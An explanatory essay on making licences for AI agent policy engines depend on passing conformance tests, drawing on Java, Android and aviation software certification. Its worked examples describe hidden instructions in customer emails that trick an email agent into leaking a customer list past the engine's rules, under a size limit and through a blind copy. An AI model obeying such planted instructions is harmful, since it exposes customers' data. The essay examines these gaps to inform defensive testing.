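# Conformance testing and licensing conditions for AI safety-control software

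## How a licence can depend on a passed test

Safety-control software runs outside an AI model and checks the model's inputs, outputs or actions against rules. It can block an action, change it, or refer it to a person. It matters most for agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as email, databases and payment services.

A buyer of AI safety-control software has to trust that its rules are good and that the software applies them, because both are hard to check from outside. A licence might help with both. The owner could permit use only while the rule set stays valid and the software keeps passing automated tests, much as licences for Java and Android have required passing a test suite. Whether this would work depends on what "valid" means and on how much the licensee would lose if the licence ended.

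### An email agent and its rules

Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers customers by email. The model drafts a reply and calls the email tool. Before the tool runs, a separate program checks the recipient, text and attachments against the shop's rules, one of which forbids sending attachments outside the company. The program blocks a reply with a spreadsheet attached but allows a plain answer about delivery times.

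The model only makes a proposal. A program called the policy engine evaluates the proposal against a rule set and returns a decision. The rule set may come from the shop, a vendor or a public authority. So the firm that signs a licence for the engine may have had no part in building the model and only a small part in writing the rules.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, sells an engine of this kind to any customer, as *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for keeping the engine separate from the model. Attackers can hide instructions in the text a model reads, so a model can't be responsible for enforcing its own limits. The engine therefore sits between the agent and its tools. It blocks everything by default, and each rule allows the use of a particular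 tool under particular conditions. The engine is much easier to test than the model because it always makes the same decision on the same request, which nobody can promise of a language model.

The software can let a forbidden email through (a miss) or stop a permitted one (a false block). The shop will hear about false blocks from its customers, but usually no one reports a miss.

### Testing, validation and certification

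A conformance test checks whether an implementation does what a written specification requires. A conformance suite is the full set of these tests for one version of the specification. For the shop's engine, a single test might consist of a sample rule, a sample email and the decision that the specification requires. Microsoft has published conformance tests for agent controls. *Conformance Testing 101*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes the limits of this testing. Testers can't try every combination of inputs, so they look for errors. A single failed test proves that a product does not conform, but passing every test gives only some confidence that it does, because the tests may have missed a fault. Conformance tests also can't cover behaviour that the specification leaves out.

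Validation checks whether the specification or rule set is right for its intended use. An engine can conform perfectly and still enforce a useless rule. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, give the example of a coffee pot. If the aim is electrical safety, a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element fails to meet that aim, however carefully the laboratory tests the cord. The word "validation" needs care in test reports because it has other meanings. NIST's *What is this thing called Conformance?* uses it for running an official test suite in the prescribed way, and in cryptographic testing it means issuing a certificate.

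Anyone can run a test, whether the maker, a customer or an independent laboratory, but they differ in what they can claim afterwards. A maker can only vouch for its own product, which is called self-attestation. Certification is a formal statement by a body other than the maker that the product meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, also requires that body to have no interest as a user. A customer can rely on its own test when deciding whether to buy, but the vocabulary has no term for a customer's attestation. Accreditation bodies assess whether laboratories and certifiers are competent. Carnahan and Phelps associate self-attestation with products whose failure would do little harm, or with markets where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. Independent certification of AI software is already on sale,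 for instance under UL's *Service Terms for AI Safety Certificate Services* (2026).

A certificate has no legal force of its own. ISO/IEC states that an attestation does not by itself give a contractual or other legal guarantee. Winfield and Studley (2023) note in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* that standards are voluntary unless a regulation demands them or a contract makes them a practical necessity. Any legal consequence of a test result must therefore come from something else, such as a licence.

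### Five meanings of a valid rule set

If a licence requires "a valid rule set", "valid" could mean well-formed, free of contradiction, authentic and unaltered, current, or adequate to the hazard. Software can check the first four, given the right reference data, but it cannot determine whether the rules are adequate to the hazard.

The engine always checks that a rule set is well-formed, meaning that the engine can read it and every rule refers to something that exists. AWS's *Policy create and update* shows the engine rejecting a rule about a tool that no connected system defines.

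Contradictions are harder to spot by eye. One of AWS's examples is a rule that allows a refund only if the customer's tier is both gold and platinum, so it can never allow anything. In another, one rule permits gold customers refunds under $100, while a second forbids gold and platinum customers any refund under $500. In Cedar, AWS's rule language, a prohibition always overrides a permission, so the first rule has no effect. The analysis tool finds such faults by turning the rules into mathematical formulas and checking them for every possible request at once. This is feasible because Cedar has no loops and keeps no memory between requests. Rules in an ordinary programming language would be far harder to analyse. However, an operator can set the engine to ignore all findings, and AWS then accepts any well-formed rule. A licence meant to certify that rules are free of contradiction would therefore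 have to require the strict setting.

The engine checks that nobody has altered a rule set by computing the file's hash and comparing it with a recorded value. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the file changes. A digital signature adds proof of who issued the file. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar use of a hash, in which an engine rejects an agent before it starts any task if the agent's definition has changed since registration.

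To check that its rules are current, the engine needs a trustworthy clock and a list of the latest versions. Someone must also decide what the engine does when it can't reach the list. If it fails closed, meaning that it denies an action when the check fails, the shop's agent sends no email until the connection returns. If it carries on, anyone can keep using old rules by disconnecting the engine from the list.

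Whether a rule is adequate depends on what can go wrong in practice. The shop's rule stops attachments, for example, but not a customer list pasted into the body of a message. *ToolGuardian* (2026) presents an engine with rules written in a logic language. It warns that these rules are an executable specification and don't prove that the policy is complete, because a missing exception or a wrong fact about a tool can still produce a bad decision. It recommends scenarios from independent authors and mutation tests, in which testers break a rule on purpose to check that the test suite detects the change. These measures help people find gaps, but people still have to decide which harms the policy should prevent.

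### What a licensor can withhold

The most familiar way to make a licence depend on a passed test is through permission under copyright or a patent. A licence condition limits that permission, so breaking it can make further use an infringement. A covenant is a promise in the licence, and breaking it is a breach of contract but does not by itself make use an infringement. The remedies differ a good deal in the United States. Google's *Contract and Copyright Remedies Available under Open Source Licenses* contrasts ordinary contract damages, which put the licensor in the position it would have been in if the contract had been performed, with copyright remedies, which include statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work, court orders and the impounding of copies.

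A licensor can also own a certification mark, which is a protected name or logo for products that meet its standard. *Conformance programs*, a guide from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, explains that a vendor may use the badge and call its product conformant if it shows that the product meets the requirements. Losing the mark does not stop the vendor's software from working.

A signing key has a more direct effect. If the engine loads only rule sets that carry the licensor's signature, the licensor can refuse to sign the next one without going to court. Withholding updates is slower, and it also leaves the customer who broke the terms running outdated rules.

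Access to a market is usually controlled by a government or a very large buyer. The US Federal Communications Commission requires certification for devices with a radio transmitter, and Carnahan and Phelps report that the certifiers must keep sampling and testing products afterwards. Proposals to license powerful AI models would also control market access. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, treats such licensing as mandatory certification before release. This kind of licence is a public permit, unlike a software licence, which is an owner's permission to use its property.

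### A clause at work

The following clause is invented, for the shop's policy engine:

> Until 30 June 2027 the Licensor permits the Licensee to copy and run the Engine, provided that (a) the Engine applies only the rule set whose hash appears in Schedule 1; (b) the Engine and that rule set have together passed version 4.2 of the Conformance Suite; and (c) before any change to either goes live, the Licensee passes the suite again with the change in place and the Licensor enters any new hash in Schedule 1. If the Licensor gives notice of a breach, the Licensee has 15 days to cure it. If the breach continues after that, this permission ends.

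Most of its parts have real counterparts in the terms for the "Certified Kubernetes" mark. Kubernetes is free software for running programs across many machines, and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) runs its conformance programme. The mark applies to a specific version of a product. Permission to use it lasts until 12 months after the matching Kubernetes version is released or 9 months after the next version is released, whichever is later. If a modified product seems to have stopped conforming, the vendor has 30 days from written notice to pass again. Participation ends automatically if a vendor leaves a curable breach of the terms uncured for 15 days. The programme relies on self-attestation. Vendors run the tests themselves and, despite the mark's name, the terms forbid them to say that the CNCF has certified their product.

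Customers complain that the agent can't send them return labels, which are small files. An employee changes the shop's rule to block outgoing attachments only if they are larger than five megabytes.

The new rule is well-formed, since the engine can read file size, and it contradicts no other rule. A comparison tool like the one AWS offers would report that the new rule set is more permissive. Such reports are useful because an added condition can loosen a rule while appearing to tighten it. In AWS's example, a shop blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition goods, and someone then limits the block to orders above 200 units. An order for 73 units, which the old rule stopped, now goes through. But the shop's employee wanted a looser rule, so the report does not settle the decision.

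The edit has also changed the file's hash. Under (a), the engine may not apply the new file until Schedule 1 lists it, so the old rules stay in force while the employee runs the suite. The suite tests the engine with a four-megabyte attachment and a six-megabyte one. The engine allows the first and blocks the second, as the rule requires. The shop sends in the results, the Licensor enters the new hash, and the change takes effect. A week later, a hidden instruction in a customer's message tricks the model into attaching a two-megabyte file of names and addresses. The engine allows the attachment because it is under the size limit, and the shop has still complied with every term of its licence.

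A test that tries to send customer records to an outside address, and passes only if the software blocks the attempt, would have caught this. But someone would first have had to think of that hazard and write it into the specification.

Suppose instead that the employee skips the retest. To let the Licensor find out, the engine could report the hash of its rule set, or outsiders could run the tests themselves. Kubernetes relies on outsiders. CNCF's *Certified Kubernetes Software Conformance* says that any end user can run the identical test, and the terms forbid vendors to prevent it. Once the Licensor gives notice, the 15-day cure period begins. Leaving a logo on a website for two more weeks does little harm, but an email agent can send many messages in that time. A safer design would have the engine immediately refuse any rule set with an unlisted hash, and apply the cure period only to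 the legal permission.

The wording also carries legal risk. "Provided that" usually signals a condition under California law, as Google notes, but the same chapter cites a court that read a compatibility duty as a covenant, or promise, and pointed to a cure provision in doing so. For a breach to count as infringement, it must also involve one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as copying, according to Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions Versus Contract Covenants* (2011). A shop that swaps one file of its own rules for another has not obviously copied or altered the Licensor's engine. A drafter can tie the term to copying and running the engine, as the clause above does, but a court might still treat it as a promise about conduct.

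Listing hashes also works only if people change the rules by hand and only occasionally. *Sapien* (2026) describes an engine that generates a new policy from each user request. No schedule could list those policies in advance, so a licensor would have to test and license the generator.

### When a free substitute exists

This works only if the shop wants to keep the licence. Cedar is open source, and so is AWS's tool for analysing and comparing rules, so a shop that loses its permission could rewrite its rules in Cedar and carry on without a licensor's tests. The change may be small, because *Sapien* works with any model and any agent framework, and connects to the agent mainly through three calls, made when a request arrives, before each tool runs and after the tool returns. The clause is meant to catch customers who would fail the suite, but those who expect to fail have the most reason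 to switch.

A mark has the same weakness. In its FAQ, CNCF tells companies that run Kubernetes only for their own use that they can run the tests themselves and probably don't need certification. These companies can benefit from the tests without being certified, but a careless one can skip them.

Withholding a licence works better when a substitute can't provide what the licence does. A free engine doesn't help if the email service accepts only messages signed by a licensed engine, or if a large customer or a law requires the certificate. However, several commenters to NTIA warned that mandatory licensing would favour established companies over new ones.

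## Java and Android: licences that required passing a test suite

Java is a programming language, together with the software that runs programs written in it. Sun Microsystems launched it in the 1990s so that programmers could write a program once and run it on any operating system. Other companies could build their own versions under licence, but programs would stay portable only if all the versions behaved alike. So Sun wrote a conformance suite and required licensees to pass it. Google later took a similar approach with Android, its operating system for phones. Both schemes led to court cases. The dispute over Java was about the legal meaning of the test requirement, while the one over Android was about the competitors that the scheme kept out.

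### How the Java kit works

Sun named its test suite the Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK), which Oracle has owned since buying Sun. The *Governance Board Minutes* (2007) of OpenJDK, the open-source edition of Java, explain the kit in detail. The board spent that meeting questioning Carla Schroer, a Sun employee who had helped to write a new licence for the kit.

The test writers mark every assertion in the specification and work out which ones they can test. They judge the test kit by how much of the specification it covers, whereas most software testers measure how much of a program's code their tests run. In 2007 the kit covered the language, the core libraries and the virtual machine (the program that executes Java code) fairly well, but some newer features less well. Passing was therefore stronger evidence of conformance for some parts of Java than for others.

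The test kit had tens of thousands of tests. Most ran automatically within hours, though some tests of windows and buttons needed a person to click and check the result. An implementation had to pass every valid test. Developers could challenge tests they thought were wrong, and Sun sometimes removed tests as a result. When Sun's partners first wrote their own virtual machines, they exposed tests that relied on assumptions true only of Sun's virtual machine. Any suite written by the maker of one product is likely to have this fault until someone runs it on another product.

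Some tests check that a compiler, which translates a programmer's text into runnable form, rejects faulty programs, and that a library reports the right error when it gets invalid input. Developers who replaced a lot of Sun's code often found error handling the hardest part to get right. The harness, the program that runs the tests, determines what counts as a pass, so the rules forbid modifying it.

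The "all modes" rule requires that an implementation be able to pass the tests under every combination of settings, apart from special cases such as a mode that only prints the version number. A version of Java with a switch that turns off a memory-access safety check would break the rule, even if it passed every test with the switch at its default. A policy engine needs the same rule if its operator can turn checks off. Otherwise a licensee could pass the tests and then run the engine with checks turned off.

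To count as compatible, an implementation had to pass the tests, and its maker had to declare that, to the best of its knowledge, it was breaking none of the rules that tests can't check. This was self-attestation, and Sun relied heavily on good faith. A developer could ship an urgent security fix without running the kit again if the change seemed isolated and the risk low. If that judgement proved wrong, Sun could ask the developer to stop claiming compatibility and using the Java logo. The clause for the shop's email engine was stricter because it required a new pass before any change went live. Each claim covered only the configurations the maker had tested, so Sun had to certify its own Java again on Windows Vista when Microsoft released it.

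### What a pass unlocks

Companies that help write a Java specification may hold patents that no implementation can avoid using. The Apache Software Foundation's *FAQ* explains that these companies must license such patents to the specification's lead company, which must in turn license them to every compatible implementation that passes the test kit. This stops a company from helping write a standard and then demanding royalties from everyone who follows it.

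Passing also allows a developer to use the Java name and logo. The consequences of failing depend on the licence. Under Sun's commercial licence, a company could not ship a final product that failed. OpenJDK's code comes under the GPL, an open-source licence that does not allow such a restriction, so a developer could ship a failing version but could not call it compatible or put the Java logo on it. *The TCK Trap* (2010), a developer's blog post, says this freedom is risky because version 2 of the GPL gives no patent protection, so the patent owners could sue both the developer and the users of an untested version.

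Licensees also have to keep up with new tests. Oracle's *Stand-Alone TCK License Agreement*, in a text marked March 2027, is for companies that implement a Java specification without Oracle's code. It requires each new release to pass the newest kit that was available a set time before the product first shipped. The contract gives this period as "one hundred twenty (180) days", so its length is uncertain. Maintenance releases of an older product may, under certain conditions, use the kit for the older specification. Oracle's royalty-free *Technology Compatibility Kit License Agreement* has a similar rule with a clear period of 120 days, but it limits only what a developer may claim. If the licence ends, the developer must stop using the kit and stop making compatibility claims based on it.

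The stand-alone licence still relies on self-attestation, but Oracle can ask for the test results. If they seem inadequate, Oracle can inspect and test the product, up to twice a year and with 30 days' notice. The licensee pays for the inspection if the product fails and the faults remain after another 30 days. The licensee also may not advertise partial compatibility, such as "90% compatible".

The current licence for open-source developers is Oracle's *OpenJDK Community TCK and EA TCK License Agreement V 4.0* (2023), which applies to version 21 and later of Java SE, the standard edition for desktops and servers. It covers implementations distributed under the GPL. It also gives developers early-access test kits for versions still in development, but passing one of these does not qualify a product as compatible. According to OpenJDK's *Gaining Access to the JCK*, the test kit is free for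 developers who plan to release a compatible version based on OpenJDK code, or who take part in OpenJDK research and repairs. A screening committee decides who qualifies. OpenJDK's *OCTLA Signatories List* includes Amazon, Red Hat, SAP and Microsoft, whose earlier Java licence had ended in a lawsuit.

### Sun v. Microsoft

In March 1996 Microsoft agreed to pay Sun $3.75 million a year for the right to copy, modify and distribute Java. Under a separate section of the contract on compatibility, Sun could issue a major upgrade with a test suite up to twice a year, and Microsoft then had six months to deliver a version that passed.

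By late 1997 Sun believed that Microsoft was distributing a "polluted" Java. Microsoft had left out the Java Native Interface (JNI), which lets a Java program call code written for a particular operating system. It had also added features to its compiler, and programs that used them ran only on Microsoft's virtual machine. Sun sued, and in November 1998 it won a preliminary injunction requiring Microsoft to support JNI and to ship its compiler with the added features switched off by default.

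Microsoft appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Judge Schroeder (1999), in *Sun Microsystems, Inc. v. Microsoft Corporation*, agreed that Sun would probably prove a breach. Microsoft objected that JNI had not existed when the parties signed, but the court accepted that Sun could add it because the contract referred to specifications "as modified by SUN during the term of this agreement". Such wording lets a licensor raise the standard after the licensee has signed. Microsoft also argued that its compiler passed with the additions switched off, and that the contract required only a mode that passed. Schroeder answered that the contract required such a mode but did not say that every compiler with one was acceptable. The "all modes" rule excludes Microsoft's argument.

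Even so, the court cancelled the injunction, because the lower court had never decided whether the compatibility terms were licence conditions or covenants. At that time, a copyright owner who was likely to win could rely on a presumption of irreparable harm, which made an injunction much easier to get, but a company suing for breach of contract could not. Sun therefore had to show first that the terms were licence conditions.

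The case went back to Judge Whyte, who decided against Sun. He held in *Sun Microsystems, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp* (2000) that the compatibility terms were covenants rather than conditions of the licence. The sections that gave Microsoft its rights did not mention the tests. The accompanying trademark licence applied only to products that had passed, which showed that the parties knew how to write a condition. The contract also gave Microsoft 30 days to cure a breach, after which Sun could usually claim only money. Sun could end the contract only if a senior Microsoft manager had deliberately broken the compatibility terms and Microsoft had left the breach uncured for a year. These cure periods would have had little effect if Sun could sue for infringement as soon as a product failed a test.

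Sun could point to testimony by Microsoft's lead negotiator that Microsoft had to run and pass the test suites for the technology to be licensed. Whyte thought Sun's argument had "some appeal" but didn't outweigh the text of the agreement.

Sun did better with its trademark. The court had already barred Microsoft in March 1998 from using the "Java Compatible" logo on products that failed the tests, and Microsoft never appealed. Whyte saw no conflict between that order and the cure periods, since removing a logo disrupts a business much less than rewriting a product before it can ship. A mark is therefore easier to withdraw quickly.

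Sun also recovered part of its injunction under California's unfair competition law, in a companion order dated a day earlier, Judge Whyte's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp* (2000). Windows was so widespread that leaving out JNI pushed developers towards Microsoft's programming tools. Microsoft therefore had to keep supporting JNI and keep warning developers about its additions to the language. The additions themselves were not unfair, because informed developers could choose whether to use them. This claim depended on Microsoft's market power, so a licensor could hardly use it against a small company that failed a safety test.

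The order also describes Microsoft's slow compliance. In March 1998 the court read the contract as requiring JNI, but Microsoft added it only after the injunction that November. The standard installation of its Internet Explorer 5 upgrade still left the old, non-compliant virtual machine on users' computers. Only a "full" installation replaced it, and users had to choose "minimal/custom" to find that option. A licensor that secures a compliant new version therefore still has to get the old one out of use.

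Sun and Microsoft later settled. Microsoft paid $20 million and agreed to stop using the "Java Compatible" mark, according to Pinsent Masons' *Sun and Microsoft settle their dispute over Java*.

### Model trains and a game-playing bot

Two later cases applied the same distinction and had different results. Robert Jacobsen ran an open-source project for controlling model trains. He accused a competitor, Matthew Katzer, of copying the project's files into a commercial product without the credits, notices and description of changes that the licence required. The trial court thought that Jacobsen could sue only for breach of contract. This left him with almost no remedy, because the software was free and the parties admitted that there might be no way to calculate damages.

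The appeals court disagreed. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, Judge Hochberg (2008) pointed out that the licence called its terms conditions and allowed copying and modification "provided that" users met them, which is the usual wording of a condition. She added that such terms might be meaningless if courts could not enforce them by injunction. The case helps licensors who care more about conduct than payment, as the owner of a safety test would. But Hochberg noted that a 2006 Supreme Court decision had cast doubt on the presumption of irreparable harm, so a condition might no longer make an injunction as easy to get as it had in Sun's day.

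Blizzard Entertainment, which publishes the online game World of Warcraft, was less successful. Its terms of use banned bots, but a company called MDY sold about 120,000 licences for Glider, a program that played the game's early levels automatically. A player's computer copies the game into memory whenever the game runs, so if the ban on bots was a condition of the licence, everyone who played with Glider was infringing copyright.

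Judge Callahan (2010), in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*, held that the ban was a covenant. The ban appeared under the heading "Limitations on Your Use of the Service", but nothing in the section made the licence depend on it. Delaware law governed the contract, and courts applying it prefer to read an unclear term as a covenant because people can lose their rights when a condition isn't met. Callahan cited Whyte's ruling in support.

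Callahan also quoted an example of the rule that infringement must involve an exclusive right such as copying. In the example, a licence lets someone make one copy of a book but forbids them to read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would be infringement, but reading the last ten pages would only break the contract. Without this rule, according to a passage of the opinion quoted in *MDY v. BLIZZARD* (Terekhov, 2010), an owner could "designate any disfavored conduct during software use as copyright infringement".

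Oracle's stand-alone licence makes the right to use the test kit "subject to and conditioned upon" the licensee's compliance, wording that Sun's contract with Microsoft lacked. But the licence only gives permission to use the kit. If a licensee ships a failing product that it wrote entirely itself, the product contains no copy of the kit, and Oracle might struggle to show that distributing it infringes copyright in the tests. Similarly, a shop that changes its policy engine's rules without permission may breach its licence without infringing copyright, and AI model licences that end when safeguards are removed face the same difficulty.

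Blizzard had also tried a technical control, a program called Warden that stopped players with unauthorised software from connecting to the game. At first Warden caught most Glider users, but after MDY changed Glider to avoid detection, it caught them only occasionally. MDY's owner wrote that he wanted to make it "bad business" for Blizzard to keep adapting its detection code. On appeal, Blizzard kept one claim, under the US law against tools that get round access controls. Warden therefore gave Blizzard a legal remedy that the ban in its terms did not, even though it no longer worked well as a barrier.

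### The Apache Harmony dispute

The Apache Software Foundation, a charity that supports open-source projects, started Harmony in 2005 to write a complete version of Java SE from scratch. In August 2006 it asked Sun for the test kit. Sun offered it free, but with limits on "field of use", meaning the settings in which people could use the tested software. Apache gave the example of a desktop computer running Harmony. Under Sun's terms, it said, people would not be allowed to put the same computer and software in a cabinet and use it as a shopping-mall information kiosk or an airport X-ray machine.

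Apache based its case on the rules of the Java Community Process, the organisation that develops Java specifications. Magnusson (2007) wrote in *Open Letter to Sun Microsystems* that these rules barred a specification's lead company from using contract terms to restrict independent implementations, and required it to license the necessary patents royalty-free to every compatible implementation. Sun had also promised publicly that open-source developers could implement its specifications. Open-source licences let people use software for any purpose, so Apache could not impose Sun's limits on its own users. Apache accused Sun of using the test kit to protect its commercial Java business.

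Sun, which had written the tests and was already licensing them commercially, favoured a different kind of open-source project. In August 2007 it announced the first OpenJDK kit licence, for implementations that were released under the GPL and included substantial amounts of OpenJDK code. According to the board's minutes, Sun reasoned that helping such projects to be compatible was in everybody's interest. Harmony did not qualify. Even if a developer had combined its libraries with Sun's virtual machine, the whole would have had to be released under version 2 of the GPL, which neither Apache nor Sun considered compatible with Apache's licence. The board generally praised the new licence, but most members wanted the kit to be available to any implementation.

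Harmony could still publish its software without passing the test suite, but it could not claim to be compatible with Java, and its users would have no assurance about patents. Better engineering could not solve this, because the limits on use did not depend on how well Harmony followed the specification.

Oracle supported Apache's position at first, but it adopted Sun's policy after buying the company, and in December 2010 Apache resigned its seat on the executive committee of the Java Community Process. *The ASF's Position on Oracle's TCK License* also objects to the rule about keeping up with the newest test kit, which Apache read as a duty to update tested software for every later version of the specification. The current licence text is narrower, because it applies to new releases and exempts some maintenance releases. But once a licensee has tested a substantial implementation of Java,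 the licence generally forbids distributing it unless the code ends up in a compatible product. Open-source projects regularly publish unfinished code, so they would be safer not running the tests at all. A licence for safety-control software should avoid discouraging early testing, since failures found early are the easiest to fix.

### Who controls the tests

Under the stand-alone licence, Oracle writes the tests and limits other ways of checking the result. Licensees may not develop another suite to validate compatibility with the same specification or use the kit to test someone else's product, and they must keep most of its contents confidential. An outsider who doubts a claim of compatibility has to rely on the maker's results or on an inspection by Oracle. With Kubernetes, any customer can run the same tests as the vendor.

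There are some good reasons for secrecy and central control. A maker that has seen the tests may prepare for them and neglect everything else, and rival suites could give conflicting verdicts. But licensees can check their own work with the kit, so secrecy does little to stop them from preparing for the tests. The right to challenge a test and the delay before they must pass a new kit give licensees some protection, but neither helps a company that can't get the kit.

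The same licence also restricts competition more directly. To qualify as a "Product", software must pass the kit's tests and have a main purpose substantially different from that of a stand-alone implementation of the specification. The licensee also may not market it as a replacement for one. A company that built a stand-alone rival to Oracle's Java could therefore pass every test and still not qualify.

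### Android and its anti-fragmentation agreements

Android is open source, so anyone may copy and change it without passing a test. Google's power over phone makers came from its own apps, especially the Play Store, which it licenses separately. Google publishes a definition of a compatible Android device and a matching test suite, and a device had to meet the definition and pass the tests before it could carry Google's apps.

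Phone makers that wanted the Play Store and Google Search also had to accept anti-fragmentation agreements, which went further than the test requirement. Financial Express' *Europe's top court upholds Google's €4.1 billion antitrust fine* reports the regulators' concern that companies offering uncertified versions of Android risked losing access to Google's apps. For example, a company that sold ten phone models with the Play Store could lose Google's apps on all ten if it sold an eleventh with a rival's modified Android, even though the eleventh would not need those apps.

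In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for abusing its dominant position. The fine covered several practices, including the requirement to pre-install Google Search and Chrome, so the total does not show how much weight the Commission gave to the compatibility terms. The Commission found that Google had restricted the development of alternative versions of Android through those terms. In September 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the findings on certain revenue-sharing agreements and cut the fine to €4.125 billion, but it upheld the rest.

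On 2 July 2026 the EU's highest court dismissed Google's second appeal, and Google cannot appeal further (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026). One of Google's grounds was that it could lawfully make the Play Store and Search licences conditional on the anti-fragmentation terms (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google LLC, Alphabet Inc. v European Commission*, 2026). Google argued that the General Court had changed the accusation. The Commission had objected to the licence condition, whereas the General Court wrote more broadly of preventing devices with incompatible versions of Android from reaching the market. The Court of Justice rejected this argument, according to PPC Land's *Google loses €4.1 billion Android fine as EU court dismisses appeal* (2026). The law firm Willkie (2026) adds that, to show that the agreements harmed competition, the Commission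 did not have to work out what would have happened without them.

Google argued that the agreements prevented fragmentation. If every phone maker changes Android in its own way, an app that works on one phone may crash on the next. Developers then have to test and repair their apps for each version, and users can't be sure that the apps they buy will run. The courts rejected this justification for the agreements. Google told reporters after the ruling that the court had failed to recognise its investment in keeping Android "open, interoperable and free". Google says it changed the agreements in 2018 to comply with the Commission's decision.

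The harm that Google described is real, and Whyte had accepted a similar argument from Sun, finding that incompatible versions of Java threatened its portability and hurt Sun's other licensees. But in that case the company breaking compatibility, Microsoft, had the market power and was using it to draw developers to its own tools. With Android, the dominant company, Google, was enforcing compatibility. A dominant company can restrict competition by imposing a test requirement that would protect competition if a smaller company imposed it.

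It also matters which products the condition covers. Google could have withheld its apps and brand from each device that failed the tests, while leaving phone makers free to sell other devices without the apps or brand. Users would still have known which phones ran standard Android. The licence for the shop's email engine is limited in this way, because it covers only that engine and its rules. If a dominant licensor also forbade its customers to run any other company's untested engine, its terms would look much more like Google's.

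Compatibility tests are especially likely to shut out rivals because they check whether products match, so a competitor's product can fail for being different even if it is no worse. A safety test suite can do this by accident. If the tests require each decision to be in the licensor's own format, a rival engine that uses another format will fail even if it blocks every forbidden email.

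## Aircraft software: approval under DO-178C and the Boeing 737 MAX

Sun and Google could withhold a licence from a company whose product failed their tests, but an airliner needs permission to fly from a government regulator, which in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The regulator approves software as part of an aircraft or a piece of equipment. Developers usually make their case for approval by following a standard called DO-178C, which concentrates on making code match its requirements. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and showed that wrong requirements can lead to fatal accidents.

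### Permission to fly

An aircraft design needs a type certificate. Makers of some standard equipment can get a separate FAA approval for the equipment alone. Software gets neither by itself, so a developer reusing approved software in another aircraft must check its service history and whether the original work was rigorous enough for the new use.

RTCA, a US standards body, publishes DO-178C, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the equivalent ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts the standard as one way to show that software complies with the airworthiness rules. Developers may propose another way, but those who use this one must follow it in all applicable respects.

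An airline can't avoid this system by switching to a free substitute, as the online shop could with its policy engine. The regulator can also act quickly. The FAA banned the 737 MAX from flying in the United States three days after the second crash, without having to show that anyone had broken a contract. After the first crash, however, it had let the aircraft keep flying and ordered changes to the flight manual.

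### Levels, objectives and traceability

Before developers write the software, engineers assess what would happen if each aircraft function failed. The severity of the worst result sets the software level, which determines how many objectives the developers must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
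| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major: for example, much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 | Statements |
| D | Minor: slightly more work or inconvenience | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

An objective is a result that the developers must demonstrate, for example, that their tests cover every requirement. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it demands much more work because it requires independence for 12 more objectives and a stricter measure of test coverage.

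Independence means that someone other than the author checks the work. The author and the checker can work for the same company, so independence is a weaker safeguard than certification by an outside body.

Developers must also be able to trace every function to a documented requirement and to the tests that verify it, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. Tracing from requirements to code reveals required functions that nobody has written or tested, while tracing back reveals functions that aren't in the requirements, such as a leftover debugging switch that turns off a safety check.

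DO-178C covers how developers work as well as what their tests find, partly because no practical amount of testing could demonstrate the very low failure rates that airliners need. The amount of work it requires depends on the software's level, which comes from the safety assessment. If engineers underestimate how bad a failure would be, the software may get too low a level, and developers can then follow the standard perfectly without doing enough.

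### Four tests for an email rule

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement, and decision coverage requires each decision to evaluate to both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose the shop's engine allows an action if the recipient is internal and either the file is not confidential or a manager approved. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight possible combinations, but MC/DC requires only four tests.

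To show that the recipient matters, the tester must make the part in brackets true, because otherwise the engine blocks the email whoever receives it. To show that confidentiality matters, the recipient must be internal and the manager must not have approved, since approval would make the bracket true anyway. To show that approval matters, the recipient must be internal and the file confidential. Each condition needs a pair of tests, but the pairs overlap:

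| Test | Recipient internal? | File confidential? | Manager approved? | Required decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | Allow |
| 2 | No | No | No | Block |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Block |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the recipient, tests 1 and 3 only in confidentiality, and tests 3 and 4 only in approval. In general, a decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests. A decision with ten conditions may need only 11 tests, instead of the 1,024 needed to try every combination.

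Tests 1 and 2 alone would achieve decision coverage. Suppose a programmer forgets everything in the brackets, so the engine allows all internal email. Tests 1 and 2 still pass, but test 3 fails because the engine lets a confidential file through. The faulty code contains only one condition, so measuring its coverage would not reveal that test 3 was needed. The tester has to get that test from the requirement. This is why DO-178C has developers write their tests from the requirements and then use coverage to find code that those tests missed.

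The rule itself has a gap because its author was thinking only of the address in the "To" line, and the specification defines "recipient" that way. A hidden instruction tricks the agent into emailing a colleague and blind-copying an outsider. The attached customer list has no confidential label, so the engine allows the email and the outsider receives the list.

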